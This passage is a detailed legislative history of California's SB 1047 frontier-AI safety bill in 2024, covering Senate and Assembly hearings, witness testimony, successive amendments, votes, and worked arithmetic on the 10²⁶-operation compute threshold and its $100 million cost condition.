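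| Good-faith errors | No protection | Protection for a developer that reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model |
| Cloud prices | One public price list for all customers | Free or cheaper access allowed for public bodies, universities and noncommercial research |
| Existing law | The bill relieved nobody of duties under other laws | It also left existing rights and remedies intact |

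The discount clause corrected a rule that could have hurt the university researchers the bill was meant to help. The protection for good-faith errors lasted only 30 days from the end of training, so a company that discovered its mistake six months after release could not have used it.

The March text also kept the words "in 2024" in the compute threshold, though the drafters had meant to delete them. Under the literal wording, a model trained in 2025 with more than 10²⁶ operations would not have met the threshold itself, and the state would have had to show that it performed like a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Wiener agreed to have the committee remove the words.

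The industry coalition objected more broadly to the definition of a covered model. It predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and argued that, by tying risk to size, the bill would miss small malicious models and burden large responsible ones.

### The witnesses on 2 April

Umberg called SB 1047 one of the most important bills the committee would consider that year and said it was at the start of "a very long journey". He kept to the usual limit of two speakers on each side, according to the CalMatters transcript. Anyone else could give only their name, organisation and position on the bill.

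Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, who was 19, spoke first for the bill. She said lawmakers had failed to control social media and that she had watched her peers grow addicted to screens. She said AI would change more, and that a handful of companies were reshaping her generation's future without its consent. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told the senators that OpenAI's models had struggled to count to ten four years earlier and could now write software. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, was there to answer technical questions, but nobody asked him any.

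Calvin also cited endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton had written that the bill took "a very sensible approach" and that the field needed legislation "with real teeth". Staff used both endorsements to answer the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, which had called the bill's scenarios "speculative fiction" with "no basis in reality". The endorsements show that leading researchers took the dangers seriously, but they are little evidence of whether a company could carry out the bill's requirements.

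Ronak Daylami of CalChamber said that terms such as "positive safety determination" and "hazardous capability" were too vague for companies to act on. She also objected that developers would be liable for failing to block every conceivable misuse, even when a third party had jailbroken the model, meaning tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. The bill was less strict than that, since it required "reasonable" safeguards and banned only "unreasonable" risks. But committee staff had complained that "reasonable" appeared in so many of the standards that the bill might be hard to interpret.

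The Chamber of Progress's senior counsel told the senators to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the companies that build models. She said developers would have to anticipate a model's dangers before they knew what it could do, and that even they did not fully understand how an AI system reached its decisions.

Staff listed 38 organisations in support, besides the sponsors, and nine in opposition. Umberg said he had received only two letters against the bill but "a bazillion phone calls". The two were probably the coalition letter, signed by several associations, and one from the Chamber of Progress. TechNet, whose members include Google, Meta and Apple, had told POLITICO in March that it looked forward to reviewing the bill and working with Wiener, but it opposed the bill at the hearing.

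### Would the bill protect incumbents?

The Chamber of Progress also claimed that SB 1047 would act as a "regulatory moat" around the largest AI companies. It argued that anyone who built a derivative of an existing model would avoid the main duties, while a newcomer that trained its own would face all of them. The group predicted fewer new models and more dependence on existing ones.

Wiener answered that Google, Meta and Amazon were members of the Chamber of Progress. He said the big companies were complaining that the bill was unfair because it favoured them, and added that "an awful lot of startups" supported it. The list of supporters partly confirms this. It includes AI startups such as Elicit and Imbue, but also many AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research, and none of the largest developers.

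Umberg wanted a fuller answer and called the Chamber's lawyer back. She said the bill defined a derivative model as one "pretty much already in the marketplace", so the rules would fall on new entrants. The bill actually defined a derivative as a model made from another model, whether old or new, so Google's next model would have counted as non-derivative if Google trained it from scratch. She could have made a stronger case by pointing out that the text set no limit on further training. An established company might have argued that a heavily retrained version of its old model was a derivative, but a newcomer would have had no old model to retrain.

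Her better argument was that small companies could not reach the threshold in 2024 but that computing would become cheaper. If the cost halved every two years, a $100 million training run would cost $25 million by 2028, which a well-funded startup could afford.

Umberg called this "a legitimate concern" and asked opponents to send him actual wording, "not a concept". Wiener said he would not agree to amendments on this point because he rejected the premise. He said he represented perhaps the largest concentration of AI startups on the planet and would never do that to them.

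### Umberg's list

Before leaving the hearing, Umberg went through the problems he and Wiener had already discussed in private, so that the answers would be on the record.

The whole bill would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. Umberg did not believe the state could have every part running by then, given its budget and technology. Wiener was willing to phase in some provisions and agreed that this could help with the budget, but he wanted the companies' safety testing to start very quickly.

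Umberg had heard that FLOPs would soon be an outdated measure for the compute threshold, and asked whether the Division could have the power to change it. Wiener first defended the bill's flexibility, saying, "If we're too precise, then we lock ourselves in." He had not really considered giving the Division that power but was happy to discuss it. This was his loosest commitment, though the idea remained in the enrolled text.

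The bill said the Attorney General "shall" sue on "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was breaking the law. Umberg asked whether that meant probable cause or reasonable suspicion, both established legal standards. Wiener admitted that the phrase was undefined and agreed to define it or take it out. He said attorneys general can normally sue without meeting a particular threshold, as long as they act in good faith, but the drafters had wanted to include one. The word "shall" made the missing definition more serious, since a low standard could have forced the Attorney General to sue on thin evidence.

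Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, whatever that defendant's share of the blame. Umberg worried that an American company that was 1% responsible would have to pay for an overseas company that was 99% responsible. Wiener worried that a company could escape paying because a jury had put 80% of the blame on someone abroad, but he promised to work on guardrails against extreme results. Both men talked about damages, but the bill's clause covered only penalties.

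The March text protected developers who made a good-faith error about a positive safety determination, but a later clause withdrew that protection if the determination was "unreasonable". Umberg pointed out that an error could be made in good faith and still be unreasonable. Wiener agreed that the two clauses needed "some massaging and harmonization".

The Division was to submit its model jury instructions to the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. Umberg said the Council normally develops such instructions itself. "I would never want to step on their toes," Wiener replied, but neither proposed new wording.

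The bill did not mention punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Umberg said courts could not award them under a statute unless it provided for them, and he expected Wiener to want them. Wiener thought every appropriate remedy should be available, for instance against someone who built a model to shut off the country's water supply, and he agreed to work on the issue. Of Umberg's points, this one would most clearly have made the bill harsher.

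Umberg told the committee that Wiener had committed to resolving "all these things, actually". Wiener confirmed this, except for the Chamber of Progress's claim about incumbents. These were promises to negotiate, and only the one on reasonable cause came with a specific choice of remedies.

### The vote and the 8 April text

Senator María Elena Durazo wanted the bill to address equity more deliberately, noting that millions of Californians still lacked an internet connection. In response, Wiener pointed to CalCompute and the bill's pricing rules and whistleblower protections. Senator Aisha Wahab, who had worked in technology, thought the threshold of $500 million in damage was already very high and called the bill a starting point. She moved that it pass.

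The committee first voted 8 to 0 and kept the roll open for Umberg, who had left. The final vote was 9 to 0, with two of the eleven members not voting. Dave Min voted yes despite doubting that the state had the expertise to supervise AI. Roger Niello had said he could neither support nor oppose the bill. Several senators who spoke had called it unfinished, so the vote mostly shows that they were willing to let Wiener keep working on it.

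The amended text came out on 8 April with the three changes that Wiener had accepted at the start of the hearing. It removed "in 2024" from the threshold, added co-authors, and adopted the committee's definition of AI. The March definition had described systems "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. The new one covered systems that "may" do so, which made it harder to argue that a program with no autonomy was not AI.

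The changes addressed none of Umberg's points. Deleted words in the 16 April print of the bill show that the 8 April text still left "reasonable cause" undefined and still included joint and several liability for penalties. Wiener began to address Umberg's points in his own amendments of 16 April, a week before the Governmental Organization Committee heard the bill.

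## The rest of the Senate, April to 21 May 2024

In the five weeks after 16 April, SB 1047 passed two more Senate committees and the Senate floor, and only one senator voted against it. The text changed three times. The 16 April amendments addressed most of what Thomas Umberg had asked for at the Judiciary hearing, the 30 April amendments postponed most of the penalties, and the 16 May amendments reduced the duties of the proposed Frontier Model Division.

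### The 16 April text

The 16 April version made the most changes. The California Legislature's print shows the deleted words beside the new ones, so readers can compare it with the 8 April text.

| Subject | 8 April | 16 April |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by the Attorney General | "Shall" sue on reasonable cause | "May" sue after finding a violation |
| Penalties with several defendants | Each liable for the whole sum | Clause deleted, but affiliates set up to avoid liability could still be jointly liable |
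| Punitive damages | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Good-faith errors about the exemption | Protected by one clause, perhaps not by another | An error reported in time never counted as unreasonable |
| Model jury instructions | For lawsuits by people whom a model had injured | For lawsuits over breaches of the developer's duties, if the Judicial Council wanted them |
| Guidance on the compute threshold | None required | Due from the Division by July 2026 |
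| Unrequested behaviour that developers must report | A "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" | Any behaviour that materially raised the risk of someone using a hazardous capability |

Umberg had asked whether the Division could change the compute threshold. Under the new text it could only issue guidance, so the threshold stayed fixed in statute at 10²⁶ operations. The guidance would have been most useful for the smaller models that the bill covered because of their likely performance.

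The change to the jury instructions narrowed the bill's effect on private lawsuits, because only the Attorney General could sue over breaches of the bill's own safety duties.

Wiener also shortened the list of guidance that developers had to follow. He removed the clause on safety practices recognised by experts in universities and nonprofits, which could have given a group like the Center for AI Safety influence over the standards. He also removed standards bodies from the list, although another clause still required developers to take reasonable measures in light of those bodies' guidance. A new provision made testing harder by requiring developers to explain how their tests dealt with the possibility that a model could help build or modify another dangerous model.

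### A new name for the exemption

The 16 April version renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption". The new name described the legal result, an exemption from most of the bill's duties, whereas the old one made it sound as if a company was declaring its model safe.

The standard for earning the exemption did not change, and neither did the comparison with weaker models or the certification under penalty of perjury.

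The new text changed a "shall" to a "may". The 8 April text required developers to determine before training whether they could make a positive safety determination, while the new one allowed them to determine whether a model qualified for the exemption. A company that never considered the question would have broken the law under the first wording but only taken on the full duties under the second. The practical difference was small, because a company could always have considered the question and answered no.

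CalChamber had singled out this requirement on 5 April, when it called the bill's demands "confusing and infeasible". The amendment weakened CalChamber's claim that developers could not train a model without a determination or make a determination without training the model. CalChamber repeated the claim in June, telling the Assembly that the bill "requires developers to make the determination before they initiate training". The amended bill no longer required this, although it still separately banned training a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption altogether that month.

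The renaming was also incomplete. The 16 April text still required developers to test whether they could make a "positive safety determination", a term it no longer defined.

### The Governmental Organization Committee, 23 April

The second policy committee dealt with how the state would carry out the bill. Its analysis, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces with the other Senate analyses, began with the laws on the Department of Technology and on states of emergency. The Division was to be part of the department and advise the governor on when an AI incident might justify an emergency declaration. The committee's chair, Bill Dodd, had written the 2017 law that added cyberterrorism to the state's list of emergencies.

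The committee approved the bill 11–0 without amending it, and five members did not vote. Two Republicans, Scott Wilk and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, voted yes. Wilk had not voted in the Judiciary Committee three weeks earlier.

Staff listed twelve opponents, three more than in the Judiciary Committee. The new ones included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association. The opposition letter that staff quoted was already out of date, because it criticised a compute threshold "in 2024", words that that committee's amendments had removed from the clause on 8 April.

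### The 30 April text

Wiener amended the bill again a week after the hearing, mainly to delay enforcement. The duties would still have begun on 1 January 2025, but courts could not have awarded damages to victims for violations before 1 July 2025. For violations before 1 January 2026, courts could not have imposed civil penalties, ordered a developer to delete a model, or shut down a model that posed no imminent threat to public safety.

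This met Umberg's request for a phase-in while still having companies start testing quickly, as Wiener wanted. It also left little means of enforcing the first year's duties. A company that was late filing an incident report in 2025 would have faced no penalty. The Attorney General could still have sought an injunction, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat.

The same amendments cleared up the leftover "positive safety determination" and in doing so changed a reporting rule. The 16 April text required a developer to send the Division its test methods and results after training if it concluded the model qualified for the exemption. The 30 April text required it to report *whether* the exemption applied. Read literally, that meant a developer whose model failed the tests had to send the results too.

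### What the state would pay

The Department of Technology estimated that the bill would cost more than $7 million to set up and more than $9 million a year after that, all from the General Fund. It wanted 26 positions, two of them temporary, and outside consultants. A single estimate covered both the Division and CalCompute, so the Senate's figures do not show what either would have cost alone.

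The estimate mainly covered staff, who would have begun to "define, scope, and implement initial stages of CalCompute", and does not appear to include the computers. A single training run large enough to fall under the bill's rules cost more than $100 million at 2024 prices, so a cluster useful for research on large models would have cost far more than the figure in the Senate analysis.

The bill would have cost less at first because CalCompute depended on a later budget and the Division would have charged fees. The Appropriations staff did not estimate how much the fees would raise, and the Legislature would have had to approve any spending of that money.

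Staff also estimated the cost of the bill's perjury provisions. A courtroom costs about $8,300 for an eight-hour day, so four two-day perjury trials a year would have cost $66,400. Jailing one person for three years would have cost a county about $87,000, and on that basis staff warned of jail costs "in the hundreds of thousands of dollars" a year. Costs that high would have required at least three such sentences every year, though Wiener said the bill applied to a handful of companies.

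Dave Min had mentioned the state's budget shortfall in April, and the Assembly's fiscal staff later cited a structural deficit in the tens of billions of dollars over several years. The Senate's fiscal analysis did not discuss the deficit directly, but it noted that the governor wanted to spend $83.1 million to make up for falling revenue in the fund that pays for the courts. The bill's $9 million a year was small next to the deficit, but far above the $50,000 at which the committee's published rules for the following session sent a bill to the suspense file.

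### The suspense file, 6 to 16 May

The committee placed the bill on the suspense file on 6 May by 7 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), and released it ten days later. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024) covers 341 Senate bills. The committee passed other AI bills that day, including one on disclosing AI-generated content, but held one on AI evidence in court. It also held two of Wiener's other bills, on field drug tests and psychedelic therapy, although he chaired the Senate's budget committee.

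SB 1047 passed by 5 votes to 0. The committee's two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote. They voted no on many other bills that day, which suggests they were less opposed to this one or were undecided.

The price of release was small. The amendments cut the Division's numbered duties from fourteen to eleven by removing three tasks:

- running confidential forums where developers could share safety practices
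- advising the Legislature on AI bills when it asked
- monitoring AI safety risks and the markets for AI models

Staff called these "author amendments", so Wiener had at least accepted them. The committee gave no reason for choosing these three. Its analysis had warned that several AI bills would require duplicate work and could lead to "inconsistent recommendations to the Legislature", which may explain the second cut. The third mattered most to Economic Security California Action, the sponsor that was worried about the power of a few large companies, although the bill kept its rules on uniform prices.

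Renumbering the list also appears to have given the Division more work. It already had to review its safety guidance at least every two years, and the new cross-references added its guidance on AI emergencies to that review. Staff did not say how much the cuts would save. Their revised analysis kept the phrase "significant one-time costs and ongoing costs" but dropped the department's figures. The floor analysis repeated that wording and gave no dollar estimate for the Division or CalCompute.

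### The vote on 21 May

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, eleven more than it needed and three days before the deadline. Shannon Grove, a Republican from Bakersfield, cast the only vote against it. CalMatters lists the votes by name but not by party. The Senate then had 32 Democrats and eight Republicans, who divided as follows:

| | Yes | No | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 30 | 0 | 2 (Ben Allen, Marie Alvarado-Gil) |
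| Republicans | 2 (Ochoa Bogh, Wilk) | 1 (Grove) | 5 (Brian Dahle, Jones, Janet Nguyen, Roger Niello, Seyarto) |

The record does not show whether senators who did not vote were absent or chose not to, but earlier votes give some indication. Jones and Seyarto had also not voted in either of their committees. Nguyen and Alvarado-Gil had not voted in Governmental Organization, and Niello had said in April that he could neither support nor oppose the bill. Allen had voted for it in Judiciary, so he may have been absent.

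Staff finished the floor analysis the evening before. Encode Justice and the Chamber of Progress had already made its arguments to the Judiciary Committee. The analysis overstated one limit on enforcement. It suggested that courts could award damages or order a shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but the bill applied that condition only to injunctions and similar orders, including orders to delete a model.

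### Why the opposition came late

The bill had opponents from the start, almost all of them trade associations. The floor analysis listed nine opponents, the same nine that Judiciary staff had listed seven weeks earlier. It left out three that had joined by the April hearing, so the true number was probably a little higher. No AI developer, startup or venture capital firm was listed under its own name. Business groups were divided, since the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce supported the bill.

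Several things probably kept the numbers low. According to Wiener, no model on the market was large enough to be covered, so most companies had no immediate reason to hire a lobbyist. The bill was also one of hundreds moving through the Senate that month. The trade associations that follow every committee were already opposed, but researchers and small developers who share open models had no comparable presence in Sacramento.

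Those developers later objected most strongly to provisions that the Senate never revised. All three spring versions left unclear what the shutdown duty required of developers once other people had downloaded their models. The April amendments addressed Umberg's questions about penalties, damages and standards of proof, but did not clarify the shutdown duty.

Criticism of the bill had been spreading online, and Wiener answered it in an open letter the day before the Senate vote. Organised pressure followed once the bill was in the Assembly. Wiener had added changes for open-source developers by early June, and in mid-June staff of an Assembly committee wrote that the bill had generated "a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception".

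By 15 July, Fortune (2024) was describing quarrels and "snarky memes" about the bill on social media. It quoted an open letter in which Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, predicted that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment. The Senate's last analysis, published in October after the veto, listed about 160 opponents. Most were startups, but the list also included Y Combinator, a well-known startup investor, and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed.

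## Amendments of June 2024 and the Assembly privacy committee

SB 1047 changed twice in the month after it passed the Senate. Scott Wiener's amendments of 5 June reduced the number of models the bill could cover and eased several duties, mainly in response to start-ups and to developers who release their models' weights. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then rewrote much of the text for its hearing on 18 June. The committee accepted more of the critics' points, but it removed the exemption from most duties and required outside audits.

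### Objections to the Senate's text

Wiener told the committee that his 2023 outline, SB 294, had drawn little comment and that the "heavy feedback" had begun only about two months before the hearing. He had since met large and small technology companies, venture capital firms, academics and advocates, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

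Small companies objected most to the performance test, which covered smaller models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations. As training became more efficient, a start-up might have built such a model on a modest budget. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported in the week of the amendments that critics also expected many models to pass 10²⁶ operations before long. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz feared that the bill would discourage investment.

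Developers of open-weight models objected to the shutdown duty because it covered copies in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying which person. On a strict reading, it covered copies that strangers had downloaded, so an open release would have broken the law.

These developers also remained responsible for guarding against harmful derivatives, and the bill set no point at which that responsibility passed to whoever made the changes.

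### What Wiener changed on 5 June

The text that went to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped the performance test. A model was now covered only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and that much computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the developer at the time of training". From 2026 the dollar figure would rise with inflation. Wiener's office had estimated in February that such a model would cost $100 million, and the amendment made that figure a legal requirement.

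Under the amendment, a model fine-tuned with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original no longer counted as a derivative. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom MultiState quoted, took this to mean that responsibility passed to whoever had done the fine-tuning. The threshold also stopped established companies from calling heavily retrained versions of their old models derivatives, which closed a gap that opponents had overlooked in April.

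But the 5 June wording did not quite achieve what Mowshowitz described. A company that fine-tuned a 10²⁶-operation model with 30% as much computing power would have used 3 × 10²⁵ operations of its own, and the text did not specify whether the original training also counted towards the company's total. If so, the company had a covered model and all the duties that came with it. Otherwise, the new model was neither a derivative nor a covered model, and arguably nobody was responsible for it.

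The 25% rule also depended on the size of a model's training run, which companies often keep secret. Wiener therefore added a duty to give people who could fine-tune a model enough information to work out whether they had passed the threshold.

The amended shutdown definition covered copies held by the developer of the original model or by anyone operating a computing cluster, instead of by any "person". It also excluded models released under licences that were not granted case by case or negotiated separately, such as the standard licences attached to most open models. This met the main objection, though awkwardly, because copies on a cloud company's machines still counted unless the licence exclusion applied. A developer might therefore have needed a way to stop a model running on someone else's hardware. Two weeks later, the committee added wording that limited the duty to copies "controlled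 by a developer".

Several smaller changes also helped developers:

- To earn the limited duty exemption, a developer had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was not dangerous. Previously it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility". The text added that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.
- A crime that a model committed on its own counted only if it involved bodily harm to a person, or theft of or harm to property, on top of the $500 million in damage.
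- Civil penalties depended on the cloud price of the computing power used in training, instead of on the whole cost of development excluding labor. The limits stayed at 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

Wiener argued that the bill now left start-ups "free to innovate without any new burdens" and called it a work in progress. Some supporters of regulation complained that restricting the bill to the largest and best-funded models weakened it and would shorten its useful life, and the arithmetic of the $100 million condition supports their view.

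### What 10²⁶ operations cost

Cloud companies rent chips by the hour, so estimating the cost of a training run from its number of operations requires assumptions. The figures here are illustrative round numbers for 2024. Suppose a chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of the time. Suppose also that it rents for $2.50 an hour and averages 40% of its peak speed, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

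Each chip then performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time, or about 69 million chip-hours. A company with about 29,000 chips could finish in 100 days. At $2.50 per chip-hour, this would cost about $174 million.

At that price the new condition made no difference, since any model above 10²⁶ operations also cost more than $100 million. It would have mattered once the hourly price fell below $1.44. Only the price varies in the table, while speed and utilisation stay the same.

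| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Is a model just above 10²⁶ covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $278 million | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| $2.50 | $174 million | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| $1.25 | $87 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No |
| $0.625 | $43 million | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | No |

A faster chip at the same rent lowers the cost of each operation, just as a price cut does. If that cost had halved every two years from June 2024, the bill would have stopped covering a run just above 10²⁶ operations after about nineteen months, in early 2026. The duties were to begin in January 2025, so a model of that size would have been covered for about a year. By mid-2028 a company could have used more than twice as much computing power as that run and still had no duties under the bill.

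Under the Senate's text, coverage would have grown over time, because the 10²⁶ threshold was fixed and the performance test reached smaller and smaller models. Under the June text, coverage would have shrunk unless companies kept spending more on training. That was a reasonable trade if the aim was to exempt small companies permanently, which is how Wiener repeatedly described it. But if the danger came from what a model could do, it was a poor trade, because cheaper chips would let more people train equally dangerous models.

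The result also depended on how a company calculated the cost. If the chips ran at their full theoretical speed, the same run would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost $69 million, which would have put it outside the bill in 2024. The bill left the method to the developer's reasonable judgment. A regulator would probably have rejected the theoretical figure, since nobody trains at full speed, but utilisation varies enough between companies that two honest estimates could have fallen on opposite sides of $100 million.

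### The hearing on 18 June

Staff for the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, published their analysis with the proposed amendments attached. It began with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that their employers had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The staff called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and defended it against claims circulating online, including one that downloaded open models would contain a kill switch.

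Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice testified for the bill again. Ari Kagan spoke for Economic Security California Action and as the founder of a start-up that used AI to build donation software for nonprofits. He said that companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised similar safety work in Seoul a month earlier. He argued that voluntary promises put the companies that keep them at a disadvantage, because competitors that cut corners get ahead.

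The first opposing witness, unnamed in the transcript, worked for a San Diego company that forecasts weather for farms and wineries. The witness conceded that the bill would not cover the company's model, but feared that a large model the company relied on might be shut down because someone else had misused it. The witness also said that the company could eventually spend $100 million on training, and that an arsonist might use its forecasts to choose a dry day to start a fire.

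The worry about relying on a large model was fair, since a court could order a full shutdown and customers would lose the service. The other worries were weaker. The $100 million threshold applied to a single training run above 10²⁶ operations, not to a company's lifetime spending. A human arsonist consulting a forecast also fits none of the harms named in the bill, so a lawsuit would have had to rely on the clause covering other harms of comparable severity.

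Ronak Daylami of CalChamber called the committee's amendments the most substantial changes so far and acknowledged that they made the bill a more straightforward list of requirements. She remained strongly opposed, saying developers would still be liable for what others did with their models, even though they were only one company in a long chain. She also thought the shutdown requirement could still affect harmless products that used a model.

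Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who had worked on cybersecurity, asked how long the tests would take. Chris Painter of METR estimated that showing a current model lacked the dangerous abilities described in the bill took less than ten weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. For a $100 million training run, that would be a single-digit percentage of the cost. Painter said METR took no position on the bill, and he warned that methods were still developing and that costs would vary between companies. Nobody at the hearing offered a competing estimate.

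Irwin also doubted that the Frontier Model Division could hire enough experts for its long list of tasks, and suggested shortening the list. Wiener said the state would have to pay the necessary salaries. He expected the Division to change further and was open to discussing it.

When asked what harm waiting would do, Wiener pointed to data privacy and social media, and called the bill's liability very narrow. He said that only the Attorney General could sue, and "only if a catastrophic harm has happened" and the company had not done its safety evaluation. The 5 June text, however, let a court impose a civil penalty for a violation even if no harm had followed. That clause was still in the bill because the privacy committee had left enforcement to the Judiciary Committee.

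Joe Patterson, the Republican vice chair, questioned another of Wiener's arguments, that the bill's liability was much narrower than companies' existing exposure to negligence lawsuits. Patterson asked whether the bill would stop those lawsuits, and Wiener said it would not. The bill therefore added to companies' existing legal risk, even if only slightly. Patterson thought something needed to happen on AI safety and doubted that Congress would act. But lobbyists had been outside his office the day before trying to work out what the amendments meant, and he wanted more time to hear from them.

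Bauer-Kahan supported the bill, which she preferred to call "reasonable" rather than "light touch", Wiener's term. She apologised for the short notice. A former regulatory lawyer, she said the committee's main aim had been a text that companies could understand and follow. She said nobody had told her they objected to the definition of critical harm, and asked whether the law should wait for a catastrophe that everyone in the room wanted to prevent.

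She was also puzzled by the strength of the opposition, because she thought the European Union's AI Act would demand much more of the same companies. Daylami replied that CalChamber had not had time to compare the amended bill with the European law, though people had told her that earlier versions of the bill went further in some respects. Daylami also could not name an enforceable federal rule that conflicted with the bill, but said her members wanted to see what came out of the federal work first.

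The list of opponents had grown to nineteen, and two more groups opposed the bill unless the committee amended it. The list still included no AI developer or venture capital firm, and some of the groups on it, such as the Flasher Barricade Association, had little connection to AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it would support the bill if amended. The Service Employees International Union's state council supported the bill outright.

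The committee approved the bill 8 to 0, and three of its eleven members, including Patterson, did not vote. FastDemocracy (2024) dates the amended text to 20 June, when the Assembly sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee.

### What the committee changed

Wiener accepted all the amendments at the start of the hearing. They both loosened and tightened the bill, sometimes in the same clause.

| Subject | 5 June | 20 June | Effect |
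|---|---|---|---|
| Limited duty exemption | Lifted most duties from a model shown to be safe | Removed | Tighter |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | An accredited auditor's certificate before use or release, from 2028 | Tighter |
| Developer's own copies of its model | Exempt, on a literal reading | Developer responsible | Tighter |
| Harms that count | Only if much harder to cause without a covered model | All listed harms, unless they came from publicly accessible information | Tighter |
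| Starting to train a risky model | Forbidden | Reasonable measures to prevent unreasonable risk | Looser |
| State and federal guidance | Developer must implement it | Developer must consider it | Looser |
| Full shutdown | Copies held by the developer or a cluster operator, with a licence exclusion | Training, the model, and derivatives the developer controls | Looser |
| Safety incidents | Reportable when listed events occurred | Reportable if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Looser |
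| Compute threshold | Fixed at 10²⁶ operations | The Division resets it from 2027 | Either |
| Fine-tuner becomes responsible | Above 25% of the original's computing power | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Depends on the size of the model |

Staff gave two reasons for abolishing the limited duty exemption. The first was CalChamber's complaint, already out of date, that developers had to judge a model before it existed. An industry argument against the bill therefore helped to remove the provision that would have relieved industry of most of its duties. The second, better reason was that if the bill assumed models above a certain size were risky, it made little sense to excuse some of them completely.

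The change mattered most to a company whose tests found nothing dangerous. Such a company could previously have been exempt from most of the bill's duties, but the amended bill required it to keep its safety protocol up to date, review it every year and file an annual certification of compliance under penalty of perjury for as long as the model was in use.

The amended bill no longer prohibited developers from starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. This partly addressed CalChamber's objections, though Daylami still called the pre-training requirements impossible. Before training, a developer still had to write a protocol that gave reasonable assurance against producing such a model. The ban on release remained, with clearer wording. Staff had worried that the old text, which told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, might require them only to try, given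 the word's dictionary definition. That reading was strained, since the clause began with "shall", but the new wording removed the ambiguity.

Developers also no longer had to implement all "covered guidance", a term the committee deleted. Instead, they had to consider applicable guidance from the Division, NIST and other reputable standards bodies. A company with a good reason to depart from federal advice could do so without breaking state law.

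In April Thomas Umberg had asked whether the Division could adjust the compute threshold, and the committee now gave it that power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Division would issue regulations setting one threshold for initial training and another for fine-tuning. It would have to consider the science, similar federal thresholds and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. If it issued no regulations, the existing thresholds would stay in force.

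Staff explained that the compute threshold might need to move in either direction, because better data and design might one day make a 10²⁵ model dangerous, or experience might show that 10²⁶ models were harmless. But the Division could not change the $100 million condition, so it could raise the threshold more effectively than it could lower it. Under the assumptions in the worked example, a 10²⁵ model cost about $17 million in 2024. If the Division had lowered the threshold to 10²⁵, the bill would have covered only models above about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the cost condition would have excluded more of them as prices fell. Raising the threshold would have worked at once. Staff recognised part of the problem and wrote that the Legislature might have to change the cost figure if 10²⁶ models became both cheap and dangerous.

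The committee replaced Wiener's 25% threshold for fine-tuning with a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computing power now had a covered model of their own, which closed the gap in the 5 June wording. For an original model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the two thresholds were equal. For larger originals, responsibility passed to the fine-tuner sooner than before, which favored the original developer over the fine-tuner. Outsiders also no longer had to know how large the original training run had been, and the committee deleted the duty to tell them.

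Staff doubted that 3 × 10²⁵ was the right threshold. Below it, the original developer had to take reasonable safeguards against harm from copies that other people had modified, even with nearly a third as much computing power as the smallest covered model. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI advised that a model's behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the original training. A developer could hardly test for everything that might happen between those two amounts, and the committee left it to the Division to find a better threshold from 2027. Responsibility for modified copies was also the open-weight developers' remaining grievance, because the bill no longer required them to switch off downloaded copies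 but still required them to guard against what people did with them.

The fine-tuning rule also lacked the $100 million condition. In the worked example, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $52 million, so the bill could cover a company that had spent about half the amount Wiener repeatedly cited. The bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so from 2027 the Division could have lowered this threshold as far as the evidence justified. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum.

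Staff found two loopholes in the 5 June definitions of "developer" and "derivative". The first definition excluded "a computing cluster", and staff asked whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a cluster and training its next model there. The second included unmodified copies of a model, and the bill exempted derivatives from most duties, so a company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and argued that the copy was exempt. The new text defined a developer as whoever carried out the training, and made that developer responsible for both the model and its derivatives.

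The new shutdown definition relied on the same idea. It limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but set no such limit for the covered model itself. An unmodified copy still counted as a derivative, so the duty did not apply to downloaded copies outside the developer's control. Staff added that a developer could build the shutdown into the hardware that trained or ran a model instead of the model itself.

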